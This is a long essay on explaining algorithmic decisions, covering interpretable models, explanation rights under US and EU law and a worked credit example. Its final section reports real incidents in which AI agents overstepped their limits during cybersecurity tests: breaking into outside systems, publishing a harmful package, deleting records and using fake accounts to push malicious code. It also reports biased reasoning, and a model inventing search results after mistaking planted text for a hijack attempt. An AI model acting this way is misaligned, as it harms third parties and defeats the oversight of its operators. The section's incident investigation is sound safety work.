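These results are good evidence that a model's accuracy does not determine the quality of the final decision, but much weaker evidence that explanations would help. Decisions have hardly improved when researchers have shown people lists of important features or counterfactual explanations. Buijsman replies that the participants did not get better at predicting the model either, so the explanations had failed to make them understand it. That is reasonable, but his case then rests on a handful of more encouraging studies. In some of them, researchers designed explanations that made the AI's answer easier to check, and people relied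 less on wrong answers.

He also argues that institutions need explanations to correct their mistakes. An applicant may accept all the facts in the file but dispute what the lender inferred from them, which is hard to do without knowing the inference. He accepts, though, that if an opaque system still leads to better results, there is no objection to it based on outcomes.

Buijsman proposes requiring an explanation of the decision, not necessarily of the AI. He describes a health insurer whose system scores each claim and automatically pays those above a threshold. Employees assess the rest without the AI's help, so a person can explain every rejection. This works because hardly anyone contests a payment. It would not suit an organisation that wanted AI to replace the employees, and someone should still test whether the system sends one group's claims to the slower human review more often.

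### Knowing a rule and defending it

Selbst and Barocas (2018) argue in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that even if the applicant gets a full explanation of the model, it may not show whether the model's rules are defensible. They distinguish two properties that people often confuse. A model is inscrutable if people cannot understand its rules even when they can inspect them, and nonintuitive if people can understand the rules but have no intuitive sense of why they should hold.

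Zerilli writes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that most research on explainable AI aims to help people assess whether a decision is justified. Selbst and Barocas think this assessment relies heavily on unacknowledged intuition. Kroll gives an example in which intuition works well. A model might learn that well-dressed borrowers repay more often, and anyone who saw this rule would object that nice clothes do not make a person creditworthy.

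Lenders use machine learning partly because it finds patterns that nobody would have guessed. A loan formula might, for example, take off half a point if the applicant filled in the form after midnight, and this might improve its predictions year after year. The rule is clear, but we can't tell from the formula whether it reflects disorganisation or penalises nurses on night shifts. Selbst and Barocas describe such cases as neither obviously right nor obviously wrong, "but simply strange".

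Selbst and Barocas recommend looking at how people developed the model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under. If the lender investigated the midnight rule, checked how it affected shift workers and recorded its reasons for keeping it, a regulator can judge how carefully it made that decision. A careful process can still produce an unfair rule, so Selbst and Barocas claim only that evidence of care can sometimes justify a model.

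### Rudin's case for simple models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin agrees that post-hoc explanations are a poor basis for accountability, but concludes that organisations should stop using black boxes for high-stakes decisions. She argues that if an explanation matched the original model perfectly, people could use the explanation and discard the model. Any other explanation is wrong about some cases. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about one person in ten, and that person may not be able to tell.

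Even if a stand-in model's predictions closely match those of the original, the two may work differently. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts have used in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS's scores that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history in the data. ProPublica's model could then predict the scores fairly well but misrepresent what produced them. Rudin would call such models "summaries of predictions" rather than "explanations".

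Her alternative to COMPAS came from CORELS, an algorithm that searches for short lists of rules. It predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

- if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest
- otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest
- otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest
- otherwise, predict no arrest

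CORELS finds the list that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if this reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is a hard computational problem, but CORELS solved it in under a minute for records from Broward County, Florida. On that data, the three rules and COMPAS had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions.

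COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin notes that if clerks mistype 1% of entries, over half of all forms will contain an error. If errors are independent, the share of forms with an error is about 73% for 130 entries (1 − 0.99^130) and about 3% for a list that needs only age, sex and prior offences. A judge can also see that the list ignores the seriousness of the current crime. COMPAS ignores it too, but Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

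The comparison is a strong argument against buying COMPAS, but a weaker one against neural networks. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it is a black box because the company keeps it secret. Rudin says its documentation suggests that people could understand the model if the company published it. The rule list also illustrates the problem that Selbst and Barocas raised. It predicts that every 19-year-old man in its data will be arrested again, including those with no prior offences. Anyone can understand that rule, but a court would still have to decide whether it is a fair reason to keep someone in jail.

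### Many models, equally accurate

Rudin claims more generally that black boxes are often no more accurate than interpretable models, at least when the data consist of meaningful quantities such as age or income. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Engineers who could read the simple models spotted errors in the records, and correcting these improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did.

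The theory behind this involves the Rashomon set, named after the Japanese film *Rashomon*. For a given type of model and set of data, it contains every model that is almost as good as the best one:

R = {f : error(f) ≤ error(best) + ε}

If the best model is wrong in 32% of cases and ε is one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every model that is wrong in at most 33% of them. Rudin explains in Scallan's interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026) that these models may be completely different from each other. Noisy data make it statistically harder to tell simple models from complex ones, and when many models are good, some of them are often simple. Rudin and her collaborators have proved several results of this kind.

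When many models predict equally well (the Rashomon set), a lender could have used another without losing accuracy, so a regulator can ask why it did not pick one that treated groups more equally. The set also limits what anyone can learn from a single model, however simple. Income may be important in one good model and irrelevant in another, so an applicant's refusal may depend partly on which model the lender chose.

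Rudin suggests two possible laws. The stronger one would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. The weaker one would make organisations that introduce a black box report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, so they would at least have to try those methods. She admits the stronger law could discourage companies from useful work if governments applied it too broadly.

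### Post-hoc explanations and language models

Babic and Cohen (2023) accept half of this argument in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*. They call post-hoc explanation "fool's gold" but think that interpretable models are sometimes less accurate, in medicine and elsewhere, and they want people to face that trade-off openly. Buijsman reports that studies have not found a clear general relationship between accuracy and explainability, which suggests that the trade-off has to be checked for each task.

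Rudin's dilemma is also weaker than it appears, because an explanation can be incomplete without being false. "You would have got the loan without the late payment" leaves out nearly everything about the model, but someone can test it by rerunning the application without the late payment. Her objection applies best to explanations that present a substitute model as the real one, and does not apply in the same way to mechanistic interpretability, which studies the original network.

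*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) defends even approximate explanations, at least in science. Experts often make good decisions but give reasons that do not match what they attended to, and people trust them because they have been reliable. Scientists also learn from models they know are simplified. Oh accepts an approximate explanation if researchers state its limits and test what it suggests against the world. For example, a medical model might point to a biological mechanism that a laboratory can then investigate. This defence does not transfer easily to accountability, because a person refused a loan has no similar way to test the explanation, and the lender may prefer whichever explanation is most convenient.

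Oh's work also leaves out generative models, and Rudin's remedy is hard to apply to them. A large language model takes in text rather than a short list of meaningful quantities, and people use the same model for thousands of tasks. Babic and colleagues favour simple models where developers can build them, but say that an equally good one may not exist for text. Even if one did, the companies that develop the leading models would be reluctant to switch.

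What an agency can be asked to show still depends on the task. If it uses a language model to score benefit claims, it could reasonably be asked to compare the model with a short list of rules. That comparison isn't possible when the model reads public comments on a proposed regulation, such as the 700,000 submitted on one recent American air-quality standard, because a short list of rules can't be used to interpret written comments.

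### Inspecting an agency's reasons

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) makes an unusual case for interpretability. American agencies have reported more than 3,600 uses of AI. Critics usually worry that AI will make government harder to understand, but Caputo argues that government already depends on black boxes, namely the minds of officials. When an examiner turns down a disability claim, nobody can check that the written reasons were the real ones, and the examiner may not know either. Courts therefore demand records and stated reasons, which hold officials to account for what they say they did.

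A neural network is different because investigators can examine and alter its internal workings. Caputo suggests that investigators might one day find activity associated with deception or pretext, or confirm that a model really considered an alternative proposed by a member of the public. Outcome tests, design records and liability cannot provide this evidence about a particular decision.

Babic and colleagues would ask why a judge's motives matter, since the appeal judge in their example reviews the decision without knowing them. But they allow an exception for a trial judge who took a bribe, so motives evidently do matter when someone has evidence of them. Caputo claims that courts settled for stated reasons because they could get nothing better.

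Caputo calls this part of the proposal speculative. It would require reliable interpretability, but current techniques give limited insight into large models. Developers would also need proven ways to make a model pursue the aims set by law. Experts would have to carry out the analysis and other experts would have to review it, so that a court could check that both had happened, much as it now does with scientific evidence. Agencies would need contracts that let them audit a supplier's model, and would have to disclose the value judgements built into it, such as which errors they will tolerate.

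Caputo also proposes that agencies keep a dossier on each system, recording its purpose, tests and versions. All of this has to cost less than the paperwork it is meant to reduce. Caputo accepts that the proposal fails if auditing costs rise in step with model complexity, and that the dossier then becomes one more layer of procedure.

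## Explaining a decision to the person it affects

Audits, design records and liability can hold an organisation to account without anyone explaining a particular decision. They are less helpful to a person who has lost a job, a benefit or a loan and wants to know why. In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced a model called IMPACT to identify weak teachers. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs because of it could not find anyone to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how the city could justify evaluating people by a measure it could not explain.

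The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh discusses the case in *The Right to Explanation* and argues that people in this position have a moral right to an explanation, whether an algorithm or an ordinary bureaucracy made the decision.

### The argument from self-advocacy

Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. To justify such a limit, she has to show that it protects an important and widespread interest from a real threat, that it does so better than the alternatives, and that nobody could reasonably reject the burdens it imposes.

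She has in mind people's interest in "informed self-advocacy". They need to be able to tell rule-makers what they want and value, plan their lives so that they qualify under the rules, and get mistakes or unfair treatment put right. Josef K., in Kafka's novel *The Trial*, can do none of this because he never learns the charge against him.

In self-advocacy, the affected person argues their own case, as when a dismissed teacher uses the school's explanation to argue hers. A school that words its explanation to make the dismissal look reasonable is advocating for itself, and the teacher may end up worse informed.

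Vredenburgh thinks the interest is weighty when an institution has power over people who cannot realistically avoid it. Punishment is legitimate only if people had the chance to obey the rule, and competition for scarce places is fair only if the competitors are about equally able to find out how to qualify. She includes some private institutions, because people give up too much by staying out of them.

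Vredenburgh argues that evidence of wrongdoing, though easier to provide than an explanation, is not enough. Her example is Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer turned him down after a personality test. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants do not have a father who is a lawyer and would not have realized what the score might mean. To contest a decision, they need to know why the employer thinks the test is relevant to the job.

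She therefore asks for two kinds of explanation. A normative explanation states the rule and the main reasons for it, so it is partly a justification. It helps people object to the rule or to how someone applied it. A causal explanation helps them plan by telling them what people generally have to do to get the result they want.

The remaining problem is that a full explanation tailored to each person may be too expensive, while one short enough for anyone to follow may leave out what the person needs. Vredenburgh proposes that organisations describe their rules in general terms and that people have free expert help in using the information. An Australian example suggests that general terms can be enough. A government system for detecting welfare overpayments assumed that people earned their income evenly through the year, so it sent mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal or irregular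 work. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct these mistakes without knowing any more about how the system had handled their own case.

This answer works less well for neural networks. Vredenburgh calls explanations of complex algorithms "possible and cheap", but she relies partly on simplified stand-in models, which may be wrong about the person asking for an explanation. She accepts that these models could create an illusion of understanding. Where the stakes are high and an institution distributes harms or entitlements, she would rule out procedures too opaque for people to learn how to comply. In practice, this favours simpler models.

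### When the law demands an explanation

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, are more sparing with explanations because they take time away from other work. A doctor who explained every diagnosis to another doctor might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients. They find that society usually expects an explanation under three conditions:

- the decision affected someone other than the person who made it
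- there is some use in knowing whether it was wrong, for example because the injured person could get compensation
- there is some reason to suspect an error, such as a forbidden input, a strange result or a decision-maker with a motive to cheat

These conditions match American court procedure fairly well. To sue, a person needs an injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy, and must then produce some evidence of wrongdoing before the defendant has to respond. No single condition is decisive, and a strong suspicion can make up for a minor injury. The law also has exceptions. A manufacturer can be liable for injuries caused by a badly designed product however it arrived at the design, so its explanation makes no difference.

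The third condition is hard on someone whom a lender has refused. If she doesn't know that the lender recorded a missed payment, she cannot suspect that the record is wrong. American law requires lenders to give reasons for every refusal. In discrimination cases, however, the person complaining usually has to bring evidence first, though statistics can be enough in employment and housing. Vredenburgh defends the difference by arguing that one credit decision matters more than one employer's decision about a job application. That is plausible for a mortgage, but less plausible when one employer after another turns down the same applicant, as happened to Behm.

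### What American and European law require

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, American lenders must tell refused applicants their principal reasons. This duty is modest, since the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act, has long allowed a lender to give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the applicant's was too short. In 2022 the consumer finance regulator warned about reasons taken from approximate models, but this was only guidance, which an agency can withdraw without changing the Act. Applicants can rely more safely on the Act and the regulation.

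The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers far more than credit. Under Articles 13 and 14, an organisation that makes automated decisions about people must tell them so and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Article 15 lets people request this information themselves. Article 22 gives them a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the effects are legal or similarly significant. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where the exception is contract or consent, the person can still give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

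In 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made it harder for lenders to avoid these duties by buying a score from another company and making the final decision themselves. The case concerned the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. According to a commentary on Mondaq, the score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The GDPR did not clearly give anyone a right to an explanation, because the phrase "an explanation of the decision" appears only in its preamble. The CJEU settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-assessment firm, had automatically rated her a poor risk. Yet the information the firm gave her suggested that her credit was very good. The firm said it had weighted certain social and demographic data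 equally, and argued that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more.

An Austrian court found in 2019 that the firm had broken the GDPR, but the city authority in charge of enforcement decided that CK already had enough information, so she went back to court. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she should receive the formula, the value the firm had assigned her for each factor, and a list of scores from the months before and after hers, so she could check the firm's account.

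The CJEU held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of its result. The organisation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" briefly and in plain language, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. It cannot use the system's complexity as an excuse. Sending only a complicated formula or a description of every step is also not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be enough, telling CK how far different data would have changed the result. If the firm's real assessment differed from the one it had shown her, it also had to explain the difference.

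A company that claims trade secrecy must hand the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied people access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

The word "actually" means that a plausible account of some other calculation would not comply. But the CJEU did not adopt the expert's list, so someone in CK's position could receive a clear explanation and have no way to check it herself. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the national court still has to decide the dispute.

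Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions, including those a person makes with an AI system's help. It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as assessing creditworthiness. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone who considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so it adds most when a human took a real part in the decision.

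It is uncertain whether Article 86 already binds lenders. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in another chapter, so its start date is still 2 August 2026, when the Act became generally applicable.

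However, legislators also postponed the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. The Act also exempts many high-risk systems in use before the later date, unless their design changes significantly. A lender could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that legislators left Article 86 alone when they postponed so many other provisions. Both arguments are reasonable, and a cautious lender would comply now. Applicants may have trouble getting help with enforcement, though. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports that several member states had not yet appointed the authorities that supervise certain AI systems.

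The GDPR could also change, because the European Commission's wider Digital Omnibus package included amendments to it. According to usd's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, agreement on the parts of the package still before legislators is expected in the first half of 2027.

### One refused loan, explained in several ways

An invented model shows how much these duties differ in practice. A lender computes

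score = 2 × income (in units of €10,000) − 3 × missed payments + years at current address

and approves anyone who scores at least 8. An applicant earns €30,000, has missed one payment and has lived at her address for two years. She scores 6 − 3 + 2 = 5, and the lender refuses the loan.

The lender could compare her with a typical approved applicant, who earns €50,000, has missed no payments, has three years at the same address and scores 13. The gap of 8 points breaks down as follows:

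- income: 2 × (5 − 3) = 4
- missed payment: 3 × (1 − 0) = 3
- address: 3 − 2 = 1

Income is the largest factor on this comparison, though another comparison might change the order, which gives the lender some choice among true reasons.

Alternatively, the lender could tell her what would have changed the outcome. She is 3 points short, and any one of these would have been enough:

- €15,000 more income: 9 − 3 + 2 = 8
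- no missed payment: 6 − 0 + 2 = 8
- three more years at the address: 6 − 3 + 5 = 8

Doshi-Velez and colleagues propose that a useful explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a factor would have changed the decision, and why similar cases came out differently. The comparison answers the first and the counterfactuals answer the second. These two answers can leave very different impressions. The address accounts for only 1 of the 8 points, but it gives the applicant a way to be approved just by waiting.

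The counterfactuals also assume everything else stays the same. If she moves to another town for a job that pays €15,000 more, her years at the address go back to zero. She scores 9 − 3 + 0 = 6, and the lender refuses her again. After a move, she would need €25,000 more.

The table gives a judgement of how each answer would fare under the three laws. A court might disagree about the borderline cases.

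| What the lender tells her | US duty to give principal reasons | GDPR Article 15 | AI Act Article 86, where it applies | Use in contesting the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The formula alone | Probably fails, because it singles out no reasons | Doubtful without a plain account of how it applied to her | Fails, because it omits the system's role | Small, unless she also has the data the lender used |
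| "Income and a missed payment" | Probably enough | Probably too little about how the lender used her data | Gives some main elements but omits the system's role | She can check whether she missed a payment |
| The breakdown into 4, 3 and 1 | Enough if the lender names the largest factors as its reasons | Probably enough with a plain description of the scoring | Gives the main elements but omits the system's role | Shows what counted most, but not what would reverse the decision |
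| The three counterfactuals | Doubtful, because they do not identify the principal reasons | A court could find them sufficient | Doubtful, and they omit the system's role | Shows which error would reverse the decision |

The counterfactual about the missed payment gives her the best chance of overturning the refusal. If her bank wrongly recorded the payment as missed, correcting the record brings her score to exactly 8, and the lender should approve the loan under its own rule. To have the same effect, an error in her income would have to be at least €15,000, and an error in her move-in date would have to be three years.

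If the lender has all its facts right, she can only dispute the rule. She might ask why a year at the same address counts as much as €5,000 of income, especially if she moved for work. She couldn't learn that from the breakdown or the counterfactuals. She needs what Vredenburgh calls a normative explanation, and none of these laws clearly requires the lender to justify its weights.

The applicant also lacks the causal explanation that Vredenburgh calls for. Vredenburgh wants people to know what generally makes someone a reliable borrower, not just which inputs would change a model's output. Staying in the same flat for three more years would raise this applicant's score, but it might not improve her ability to repay.

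### The burden on the individual

A common objection to individual rights is that they leave the work to the person with the least time and expertise. CK's case supports this objection. She won in an Austrian court in October 2019, but the CJEU didn't rule on what information she should receive until more than five years later. Most people would not have pursued a dispute over a €10-a-month contract for that long.

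Another part of the objection is that individual explanations miss harm to groups. Suppose the points for years at an address count against recent immigrants. Each of them could receive a true explanation and find no mistake in it, without learning that the lender refuses immigrants much more often than other people. American employment regulators look for this sort of pattern directly, and suspect discrimination if a hiring procedure selects members of one group at less than about 80% of the rate for the most successful group. By the same test, a lender that approved 700 of 1,000 applicants from one ethnic group and 550 of 1,000 from another would fall just below the threshold, with a ratio of 79%.

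Vredenburgh agrees that it is neither realistic nor desirable to expect people to deal with every institution alone, since they have other things to do. This is one reason she wants them to have free experts and advocates. When Indiana automated its welfare decisions, people received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker they could call to find out which document or signature was missing. An expert who helps many people can also notice patterns. If many applicants like Behm consulted the same adviser, the adviser could see that employers were systematically shutting them out and explain this to them.

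This is a good reply to the first part of the objection, provided someone pays for the advisers. It is weaker on group harm, because advisers mostly meet people with complaints and may know little about the people the lender approved. A regulator with the lender's full records can measure a disparity much better. Vredenburgh also does not claim that explanations are sufficient. She points out that people can't use an explanation to overturn a decision without an appeals process, and that it is sometimes better to create more ways to obtain a good than to advise people on the only one.

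### Checking explanations against the law by machine

Software might reduce the burden by checking notices before or after an agency sends them. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) presents a program that checks whether an explanation is consistent with the law behind it. The paper tests the program on CalFresh, California's food assistance programme, which requires counties to explain in writing why they approve, refuse, reduce or end someone's benefits.

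A language model first translates the CalFresh regulations into logical rules, such as "if a household's gross income exceeds the limit for its size, it is not eligible". It then translates the reasoning in the county's notice into the same form. The program adds the facts of the case and passes everything to a solver, which checks whether all the statements can be true together. If they cannot, the solver identifies a small set of legal provisions involved in the contradiction.

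In one case, San Diego County ended the benefits of a man living alone because his income was too high. His monthly income was $2,678.41 ($728.11 in wages and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits), above the program's limit of $2,082. The solver found the explanation consistent with the regulations. When the researchers kept the explanation but changed the decision to "eligible", the solver reported a contradiction and identified the income rule.

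They repeated this with 50 appeal cases, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. The solver gave the right verdict on about 98% of the original and altered cases. It was worse at identifying the relevant provisions, scoring between 0.51 for income and 0.83 for citizenship, where 1 means it found all of them and added no others.

The altered cases make this an easy test, since a county is unlikely to tell people that they qualify because they earn too much. Real notices are more likely to be vague, incomplete or factually wrong, and the experiment reveals little about how many of those faults the program would catch. A notice of "failure to cooperate" could pass if the regulations recognise that ground, even though the recipient wouldn't know which form to send. The program might do better with a case like CK's, in which the credit-assessment firm's information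 suggested very good credit, but the firm's actual rating led the phone company to refuse her.

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla stress that a contradiction shows a fault in the explanation, not necessarily in the decision. They also accept that logical rules cannot fully capture discretion or open-ended legal standards.

Credit decisions would be harder to check this way because no statute sets out who should get a loan, as welfare regulations do for food assistance. A regulator could instead check refusals against the lender's own formula. A program could confirm that the invented applicant would have scored 8 without the missed payment, but it could not determine whether the formula was fair. It also could not detect that the lender had used a different formula from the one it supplied, as long as the explanation matched the supplied one.

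## Explaining why an advanced AI system misbehaved

An AI agent's action is harder to check than a lender's refusal, which comes from one calculation that a regulator with the formula can repeat. An agent is a language model that carries out a long task by running programs and using other systems. It may take more than a thousand steps, and any harmful step can depend on everything before it. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), among others, had to explain why agents had attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests.

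Investigators of such an incident follow much the same steps as they would for a rail accident. They secure the records, establish what happened, propose causes, test them, and publish enough for someone else to repeat the work. Interpretability can help at each step, though in these cases investigators learned more by rerunning the model with one thing changed.

### Securing the records

The main record of what an AI agent did is the transcript, which contains the agent's instructions, written reasoning and actions, and the responses it received. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents after searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. The search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff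 found them in August while gathering material for an inquiry by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It first searched for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. Anthropic reports that this search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Finding the known cases again is a good check on the method, but it gives little idea of how often the search would miss a case unlike them.

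Investigators who want to look inside the model also need the exact version that misbehaved. With its weights and the complete text, they can rerun the text and recover the model's internal activity at each step. They can't do this if the developer has deleted that version or kept only a summary of its reasoning.

### Establishing what happened

All four incidents took place in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. The same outside company built all the exercises. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but because of a configuration mistake, they did. None of the prompts listed the systems the models were allowed to attack, and the safeguards that normally block hacking were off, as is standard in such tests.

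- Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, published a harmful software package, which 15 outside machines installed. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that examine new packages. The model then used login details that had leaked from one of them to enter a company's database.
- Opus 4.7 confused a real company with the exercise's fictional target, which had a similar name. It copied user data and deleted records.
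- An internal research model broke into unrelated systems after its target shut down, and stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.
- An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

Reading the transcripts was enough to establish this much, although each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours. With records that long, interpretability tools can help readers find steps where the model's internal activity does not seem to match its written reasoning.

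### Proposing causes and testing them

AI behaviour that looks sinister can have an innocent cause. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of Opus 4.5, which made up search results when testers planted defamatory material about Anthropic in the real ones. It looked as if the model was deceiving people to protect Anthropic. Closer inspection showed that it had taken the planted text for an attempt to hijack it, and its training had taught it to ignore such attempts. The setting matters as well as the model. Slides that Carnegie Mellon University (2026) prepared for a NIST workshop on AI incidents describe an AI system's behaviour as closely tied to its data, its components and the context in which people use it.

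In July, Anthropic initially described its own incidents as closer to operational failures, saying that Claude had attacked real systems because it apparently believed they were part of the simulation. In September Anthropic withdrew this explanation, admitting that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now blamed two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

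Some of the evidence about Mythos 5 came from reading its written reasoning. The model treated 72% of the responses it received as part of a simulation and did not address whether another 27% were real. It clearly identified only three responses, about 1%, as signs of the real internet. The researchers then showed each response on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the responses to be from real systems. The model could evidently recognise signs of real systems, so something about the run itself must have changed how it interpreted them.

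The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after settling on its plan, the model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, it almost never did. It admitted possible harm more often when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not read (27% of answers, compared with 13%). Because these answers varied with the wording of the question and came from the model under investigation, they are not conclusive evidence of what it had "known".

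The researchers got firmer results from reruns, because they could change one thing and see whether the model's actions changed. They went back to the moment before Mythos 5 committed to its plan and added signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the added signs. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

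Another set of reruns tested whether reminding Mythos 5 which systems were in scope would make it stop. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier, and never without a reminder. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model continues with a course of action largely because it has already started. Reruns that begin partway through a transcript may exaggerate this effect, because the model's earlier misbehaviour is already in its context.

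Finally, the researchers examined the model's internal activity with two tools. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) translates activity into a paragraph of text. The template lens measures how closely activity resembles what usually comes before a particular word. Mythos 5 referred to its environment as simulated at 234 steps, and at 44 of these (19%) the NLA's text described something real. Using the template lens, the researchers found that activity linked to words such as "probably" and "perhaps" was slightly more common when the model called its environment simulated (11.6% of positions, versus 8.2% in similar text).

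In 4% of 2,430 answers to follow-up questions, the NLA also described the model as making excuses to continue. But the model was arguing for continuing in those answers, so the NLA may only have been describing the text. NLAs can also produce made-up descriptions. Anthropic considers the internal evidence weakly suggestive and trusts it less than the model's written reasoning and answers.

Both tools read internal activity without changing it, so they cannot show that a hidden doubt affected what the model did. Goel and colleagues had better evidence about Claude 3.5 Haiku's wrong answers because they turned down the suspected cause and accuracy recovered. The case against Mythos 5 rests mainly on the reruns and the comparison with separate copies, and it would be nearly as strong without the internal evidence.

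The other incidents looked similar but had different causes. When the researchers reran the research model from the point where it had stopped, it stopped again in only 5.5% of runs, so its restraint may have been luck. But when they gave it a command for ending a broken exercise without penalty, it always used it within four turns of finding that its target was gone. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that it was allowed to attack. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to proceed. Testers can use both findings immediately by giving models a way to stop and saying exactly what they may attack.

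It is less clear what in the models' training was responsible. Anthropic found biased reasoning during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, but the biased reasoning did not become more common as that stage went on. The company could not identify a single root cause, though it found that adding exercises designed to teach good conduct reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. Only a developer can investigate the role of training, because nobody else has the training records.

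### The British test

AISI's incident happened in its own tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times between 25 and 28 July, and that 19 actions in 10 of these runs went beyond what it had permitted. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) included such actions. That leaves one run with such actions among GPT-5.6 Sol's 35, or about 3%.

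In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to press the stranger to accept it. The attempt failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that it caused no real-world harm.

UK AISI's test setup contributed to the misbehaviour, which an inquiry that looked only at the model would have missed. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the conditions as deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were prohibited from doing on the internet. The instructions for some exercises also mistakenly prohibited the model from using the network it needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of the 10 affected runs.

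Anthropic and AISI both published analyses on 23 October. The two teams had discussed their findings and agreed to let a few researchers on each side read the unredacted transcripts. This made both reports better informed, but agreement between the reports is weaker confirmation than if the teams had worked independently. Both organizations also had a stake in the result, since Anthropic had built the model and AISI had run the test.

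Anthropic examined the worst run in depth and then the other eight. According to XenoSpectrum, Mythos 5 repeatedly tried to guess a password on the test computer in six of those eight. Anthropic judged the worst run about as serious as the software package incident, though the model had strayed slightly less from its task because it had tried permitted methods first.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) presents AISI's analysis, which draws on the models' actions, full written reasoning and answers to questions, but not on readings of their internal activity. When an agent's transcript on a long task becomes too long for the model to take in, software replaces it with a summary. In the main experiment, the researchers edited the summary that Mythos 5 would have had just before it submitted the harmful code, adding up to 16 pieces of information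 showing that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation, or asked it about the situation.

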